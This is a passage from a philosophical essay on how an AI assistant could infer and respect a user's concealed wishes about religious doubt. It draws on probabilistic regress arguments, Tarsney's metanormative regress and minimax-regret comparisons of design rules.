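Only the last term contains an unknown probability. If a is below 1 and b is above 0, then a − b is a fraction, its powers shrink towards zero, and the unknown term disappears. The rest adds up to

P(2) = b / (1 − a + b).

With the invented values a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the chain settles at about 0.67. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, it settles at 0.25. The table shows how quickly the chain settles. In each range, the lower figure assumes that the highest wish is certainly not as displayed, and the upper figure assumes that it certainly is.

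| Levels above the wish to conceal | P(2) when a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | P(2) when a = 0.7, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.34 to 0.83 | 0.16 to 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.44 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.65 to 0.68 | about 0.25 |
| Endless | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect fading foundations. A wish ten steps up can change the result by only about 0.03 in the first case and by less than 0.01 in the second, so the assistant could be completely wrong about that wish with little effect on its answer. This answers the most alarming version of the regress. The assistant does not need infinitely many models, because one rule linking neighbouring levels is enough, and it does not need certainty about Mara's highest wishes.

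The table also shows how much the last wish can matter if people have few levels, as has been suggested. If Mara's series stops one step above her wish to conceal, the last wish can move P(2) anywhere from 0.20 to 0.90. A short series is easier to describe than an endless one, but it makes the assistant depend much more on the level it knows least about.

### When the chain does not settle

The unknown term disappears only if neighbouring levels are not too tightly connected. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, so that each level is as displayed exactly when the next one is. The equation then reduces to P(n) = P(n+1), so all the levels have the same probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

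The links can also vary from level to level, moving closer to this extreme at higher levels. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that the probability at the bottom still settles on a value that doesn't depend on the top if the links approach the extreme slowly, but not if they approach it fast enough. In one of their examples, as the chain gets longer, the probability at the bottom approaches 3/8 plus half the probability at the top. If nothing is known about the top, the probability at the bottom of even a very long chain could be anywhere between about 0.375 and 0.875.

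This describes a certain kind of person rather well. Someone who keeps up a pretence has good reason to do so consistently. If Mara is only pretending to be content, she will also pretend to be at peace with her contentment, and to approve of being at peace. If she is sincere about one of these, she is probably sincere about all of them. So for her, a is close to 1 and b is close to 0.

Frankfurt's decisive commitment tends to produce the same pattern. A person whose mind is made up has the same attitude at every level, and she will either show it at all of them or hide it at all of them. The two proposed endings of the regress therefore conflict in her case, because the more completely her commitment settles what she wants, the less the assistant can rely on the chain to converge. The chain works best for people who are muddled or half-hearted, whose sincerity at one level only roughly predicts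 their sincerity at the next.

### Where the numbers come from

When the chain settles, a and b alone determine where. They are the rates at which people's displays at one level are true, given whether their displays at the next level are true. Together they link what people want to what they show, so they form a concealment model.

Small disagreements about a and b can change what the assistant should do. Suppose it can say only that a lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that the result rises with both numbers, so its lower limit comes from the lowest values of a and b and its upper limit from the highest. P(2) is therefore between 0.25 and 0.67. Using the earlier figures of +4 and −6, booking the weekend course is worth about −2.7 to Mara on average if P(2) is 0.67, and the assistant should not book it. If P(2) is 0.25, booking is worth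 +1.5, and the assistant should go ahead. Looking further up the series would not narrow this range, because both limits already take infinitely many levels into account.

The values of a and b can differ between levels, and the links nearest the bottom matter most. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.1 link level 2 to level 3, while 0.9 and 0.2 apply everywhere above, then P(2) is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.5. If the pairs are swapped, P(2) is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.38. Booking is worthwhile only when P(2) is below 0.4, which is true only in the second case. An assistant that can gather only limited evidence should therefore focus on how people talk about their secrecy, and gather very little about their more elaborate reflections.

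Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example of a chain that works, using a bacterium called Barbara. A bacterium has some trait with probability 0.99 if her mother has it and 0.02 if her mother does not. Even if the chain of mothers runs back without end, the probability that Barbara has the trait is still two thirds. They then ask how this differs from a fairy tale with the same structure, in which mothers pass the power to turn princes into frogs to their daughters. The arithmetic is equally sound in both cases, but they answer that only the bacterial example is connected to the world, because researchers have measured its probabilities by counting how many daughters have the trait when their mothers have it and when their mothers do not.

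To measure a and b for people like Mara, researchers would need a group whose true wishes at two neighbouring levels they already knew, so that they could compare those wishes with what the people displayed. At level 1 there is sometimes a record to compare with, such as an official count of votes. At levels 2 and 3 no such record exists, and the people whose wishes would be most informative are the ones who conceal them best. Until somebody finds a way to learn people's true wishes at these levels, a and b can't be measured for a chain of higher-order wishes.

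One could treat a and b as uncertain too, and support each with its own chain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg allow this, and show that even a branching network of such chains can converge. But each new chain adds more conditional probabilities, which must also come from observation.

The chain is also an indirect way of arriving again at r, the share of the discontented who admit it. Of the 200 admitted doubters in Mara's region, 150 said they were content to keep quiet and 50 admitted their discontent. If two thirds of the 150 meant it, then 100 people are content and 100 are not, so r is 0.5. If only a quarter meant it, about 162 are discontented and r is about 0.31. Choosing between the two chains means choosing between these values of r, which could not be done from the survey.

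## On what grounds can an assistant stop asking?

The assistant cannot measure how truthfully Mara displays her higher-order wishes, but it still has to plan her week. Whether it keeps the day of worship free for the service or offers her a way out, it acts on some view of her. Its evidence will be incomplete whenever it stops asking, so the grounds for stopping have to come from something other than the data.

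*A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar series. An AI agent that repairs its own failures has to assess its work against some benchmark. It can fail at assessment too, so it also has to assess its assessments, and so on, and no finite system could complete them all. The series might end with feedback from the environment, a built-in capacity, tolerance for imperfect repair, or a less demanding idea of self-repair, but each of these has a drawback. Mara's assistant gets no feedback on whether she wanted her doubt hidden and has no built-in capacity to read her wishes. It could still tolerate some mistakes about her, or adopt a less demanding idea of what respecting her wish requires.

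### A principle that applies even to people who doubt it

The regress about moral uncertainty needs a stopping point too. Someone who is unsure whether Kant or the utilitarians are right may also be unsure how to choose between them, and so on. Some of these regresses converge, but Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative Regress*, points out that several well-known methods violate the conditions for convergence, including following the most probable theory. He therefore looks for a principled place to stop.

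Tarsney calls a norm *internal* if it applies to a person only when she believes it strongly enough, and *external* if it applies whatever she believes about it. He argues that at least one norm is external.

1. A choice is rational only if some true norm permits it and applies to the person choosing.
2. Suppose all norms are internal. Then someone who thinks that a rival norm might forbid her choice cannot rely on the norm that permits it, unless a higher norm permits the choice in spite of her doubt.
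3. At every level, a reasonable person should give some probability to a norm that forbids whatever she is considering.
4. It is at least sometimes possible to choose rationally.

If all norms were internal, the first three claims would leave a reasonable person with no permissible choice, which contradicts the fourth. The argument is about idealised people who can reason without time or effort, but Tarsney thinks its conclusion also holds for us, who try our best to reason like them.

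The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has questioned the second claim. A guitarist playing a familiar chord does not wonder which string is which, although he would not bet his life on it, and people may similarly act on a norm without feeling doubt about it. Mara's neighbours likewise feel no doubt about her faith. As Sepielli concedes, the absence of doubt explains how people manage to act but does not show that they are right to.

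If one norm has to be external, the simplest candidate is the true moral theory, which a person would then have to follow even if she could not identify it. Tarsney's main objection uses a case from Podgorski. Someone gives equal probability to two moral theories and must choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Under each theory, one outcome is worth 1 and the other −2, but the outcome that is good under one theory is bad under the other. The gamble is therefore worth −0.5 on average under both, and whichever theory is true forbids it. Now suppose she knows that each outcome will occur only if the theory under which it is good is true. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1, but the true theory still requires her to take the safe option, which she correctly knows to be worse.

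Tarsney proposes that people choose the option with the highest expected *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing it, averaged over their uncertainty. This principle gives the right answer in Podgorski's case. It takes a person's moral doubts into account but not her doubts about the principle itself, so the series stops at the second level. Tarsney argues that this stopping point is not arbitrary, because being rational means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about what one has reason to do, and a belief about what is rational is a different kind of belief.

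For Mara's assistant, "do what she really wants" is like the rule "follow the true moral theory". It may be the correct standard, but it gives no guidance when her wants are hidden. Tarsney's principle is more useful because it lets the assistant weigh what she might want without first proving that this is the right way to decide. But Tarsney takes a person's probabilities as given, so the principle can't be used to work out how likely it is that Mara attends out of fear. The regress about concealment is about where the assistant should get that probability.

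He also suggests that someone who finds deliberation burdensome may have grounds to reject the second claim. This suggests a practical reason for the assistant to stop, since each answer gives away a little more about Mara. It could stop when the harm to her from another question would outweigh the value of the answer. But to judge that value, it would have to know how likely she is to tell the truth.

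### Arbitrary and impractical stopping points

Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, raises the problem for people who design AI systems. She argues that designers should avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about which moral decisions a system should make and how it should reach them, and that this leads to a regress. Suppose half of a design team wants Mara's assistant to mention the weekend course and half wants it to keep quiet. They could take a vote, but some might prefer to follow expert advice. They would then need a method for choosing between voting and advice, and might disagree about that too.

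Robinson argues that existing strategies for the philosophers' regress stop at points that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and she proposes one she considers better for designers. Both objections also apply to stopping the regress about concealment. Armstrong's limit of two levels above the ordinary second-order preference is easy to program but hard to defend to someone who would prefer three. Maximising expected value over everything Mara might want is well justified, but nobody can supply the probabilities it requires.

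### A standard for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant with broad duties should follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than target a person's preferences. Their reason is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and across contexts. More generally, they argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake in them has negotiated and agreed on. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another on a single scale.

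An assistant could follow the example of a good human secretary, who can be discreet without a theory of her employer's second-order preferences. She sees his diary and may well guess that he has lost his faith, but she does not mention her guess. She keeps the diary away from visitors and helps if he asks for a quiet weekend. If Mara's assistant behaved the same way, it might still fail to give her what she wants, but it would have done what an assistant owes her.

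The difficulty is in reaching the agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to systems that add up people's preferences, partly because such systems can reward people for misstating them. Negotiations can too. If Mara told a town meeting that assistants should help people leave the church discreetly, her neighbours would wonder why she cared. If all the doubters kept quiet for this reason, the town would agree on a standard that suits the devout, and the agreement itself would be based on self-censored data.

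A broader negotiation would reduce the problem. People from many places could agree on one standard for every private matter an assistant might notice, such as illness, debt, a job search or a loss of faith. Someone who argued for strong protection would then reveal very little about which of these applied to her.

### Three rules for Mara's assistant

The table compares three rules that a designer might consider.

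| Rule | What it assumes | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best estimate of what she wants | The concealment model is right about people like her | Anyone who differs from the people the model describes |
| Stay silent unless she raises the matter | Anyone who wants help can safely ask for it | People who conceal under pressure and dare not ask |
| Make the same offer to every user | People can use the offer unseen, and believe that they can | People who distrust the offer or do not admit the doubt to themselves |

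An assistant that acts on its best estimate uses everything it knows, and would do best on average if the concealment model were correct. But its actions then reveal its guesses. Suppose assistants in Mara's town suggest other plans for the day of worship to 100 people they suspect of doubting, and 80 of them really do doubt. A relative who knows how the assistants work and sees the suggestion on Mara's screen can conclude that the chance she doubts is 80%, not the town's 20%. A doubter who was content to keep her doubt secret could be exposed because the assistant guessed it correctly.

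Staying silent avoids this, and it suits people who endorse their own concealment. It doesn't help people who are pressured into concealment, because the fear that keeps them going to church also keeps them from raising the subject. Nor is a silent assistant neutral, since it still arranges Mara's week around the service and reminds her when to leave. In a town full of secret doubters, silent assistants would help convince each doubter that all the others believed.

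Under the third rule, every user might receive the same page once a year. It would explain how to keep plans off a shared calendar, how to step back from a religious or family commitment, and what the assistant would keep private. Mara would receive it whatever she believed, so a relative who saw it on her screen would learn nothing about her.

Mara's next action could still give her away. If 60 of the town's 200 doubters and 40 of its 800 believers click on the offer, then 60% of the people who click are doubters. Designers could reduce this risk by printing the full advice on the page so that nobody has to click, though they would have to accept that some believers will resent the page. If only users in devout towns received the paragraph about religion, the page would reveal something about the town but nothing specific to Mara.

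The choice between these rules depends partly on whom the assistant represents. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an artificial agent should act as a proxy for "low-level agents", such as its individual user, or for "high-level agents", such as designers, distributors and regulators. A proxy for Mara would try to estimate what she wants. A regulator choosing one rule for many thousands of users can compare how they fare as a group under each rule, without deciding which of them is like Mara. The regulator's position is easier to defend because experiments can reveal a group's motives but not Mara's.

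### How the costs change the answer

Suppose the assistant is sure that Mara doubts and must decide whether to raise the subject with her. Using invented figures, suppose speaking up does her 10 units of harm if she wants the concealment, silence does her 4 units if she does not, and the other two outcomes do no harm. If p is the probability that she does not want the concealment, speaking does 10(1 − p) units of harm on average and silence does 4p, so speaking is better when p is above 10/14, or about 0.71.

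If the assistant relies on the 200 admitted doubters, it knows only that between 0 and 75% of them want concealment, so p could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Speaking is better in part of this range and silence is better in the rest. One method for such cases is *minimax regret*. The assistant works out how far each action's expected loss could exceed that of the best alternative, at most, and picks the action with the smallest maximum.

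Speaking has its largest regret when p is 0.25. Its expected loss is then 7.5, compared with 1 for silence, so the regret is 6.5. Silence has its largest regret when p is 1. Its loss is then 4, compared with 0 for speaking, so the regret is 4. Under minimax regret, the assistant should therefore stay silent. It should speak instead if Mara's loss from an unwanted silence is greater than 6. For example, if that loss is 8 rather than 4, the largest regrets are 5.5 for speaking and 8 for silence.

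That cost is how much it hurts Mara to go on pretending, and she hides it as carefully as everything else. If silence costs her 8 rather than 4, she has more to complain about, but complaining is no safer. The assistant chose minimax regret because it could not find out whether she wants the concealment, but to use this method it has to know how much she would mind if she did not want it. Allowing for every possible cost does not help if the costs have no upper limit, because then the regrets have none either and the method gives no answer. Ghosh and Roth's analyst had a similar problem with people who might put any price on their privacy.

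Minimax regret also depends on a guess about p. With only two actions, it always picks the one with the lower expected loss at the midpoint of p's range, which here is 0.625. If p were 0.625, 125 of the 200 doubters would be discontented. Only 50 said they were, so r, the share of the discontented who admit it, would be 0.4. An assistant that uses minimax regret to avoid guessing how candid people are therefore acts as though r were 0.4.

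Another cautious method is to choose the action whose worst expected loss is lowest. The worst expected loss is 7.5 for speaking, and for silence it is the loss from an unwanted silence. If that loss is 7, this method favours silence, while minimax regret favours speaking. Tarsney's principle cannot decide between the two methods, because it requires a single probability and the assistant has only a range.

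On these figures, making the same offer to everyone does better if the annoyance to each user counts as 1 and half of the people who conceal under pressure use the offer and avoid the harm of silence.

| Action | Largest regret if an unwanted silence costs 4 | Largest regret if it costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speak to Mara | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Stay silent | 4 | 8 |
| Make everyone the same offer | 3 | 5 |

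The offer has the smallest regret in both columns, so the assistant would not need to know which loss is right. However, this depends on how many people use the offer. If an unwanted silence has a loss of 8 and fewer than about 44% of the people under pressure use the offer, speaking has the smaller regret again. Designers could count the people who used the offer but not those who wanted to use it and did not dare.

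### Is a fixed rule a concealment model in disguise?

One might object that any fixed rule contains an unstated assumption about how people conceal, as minimax regret did. With the original losses, for example, an assistant that always stays silent acts as though p were below 0.71 for every doubter.

One can act as though a claim were true without asserting it. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of evidence does not declare that he is probably innocent. The official ballot that Chile introduced in 1958 gave all voters the same privacy, including those proud of their politics, so nobody had to work out which farm workers were afraid of their landlords. One can publicly defend the secret ballot by describing what happens to people when others can find out how they voted, without claiming anything about how any particular person votes or whether she would like to hide it.

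A rule for assistants could be defended in the same way. Someone who is content with her secret can object to the best-estimate rule because it might expose her, while someone who conceals under pressure can object to the silence rule because it leaves her situation unchanged. The uniform offer gives the person under pressure some help, and the contented person can ignore it, so both have less reason to object. To make this argument, designers need to know that both kinds of people exist and roughly what each has to lose, but not which kind Mara is.

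This reply seems to me to answer the charge that a fixed rule must describe Mara, but the choice of rule still depends on some assumptions about concealment. Someone who rates the harm of an unwanted silence at 8 will want a different rule from someone who rates it at 4, and the people who know that harm from experience are among the least likely to join a public discussion.

Another advantage of an openly stated rule is that Mara can read it. She would know in advance what the assistant would do if it guessed her secret, and could decide what to let it see. If the assistant acted on its best estimate instead, she would have to predict the conclusions of a model she cannot inspect.

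The rule might still serve her badly, and she would be unlikely to say so. Designers could ask people who have left devout towns whether a page of advice would have helped them when they lived there. Their answers would be useful, although people who now find it easy to speak openly may misremember how much they once wanted to.
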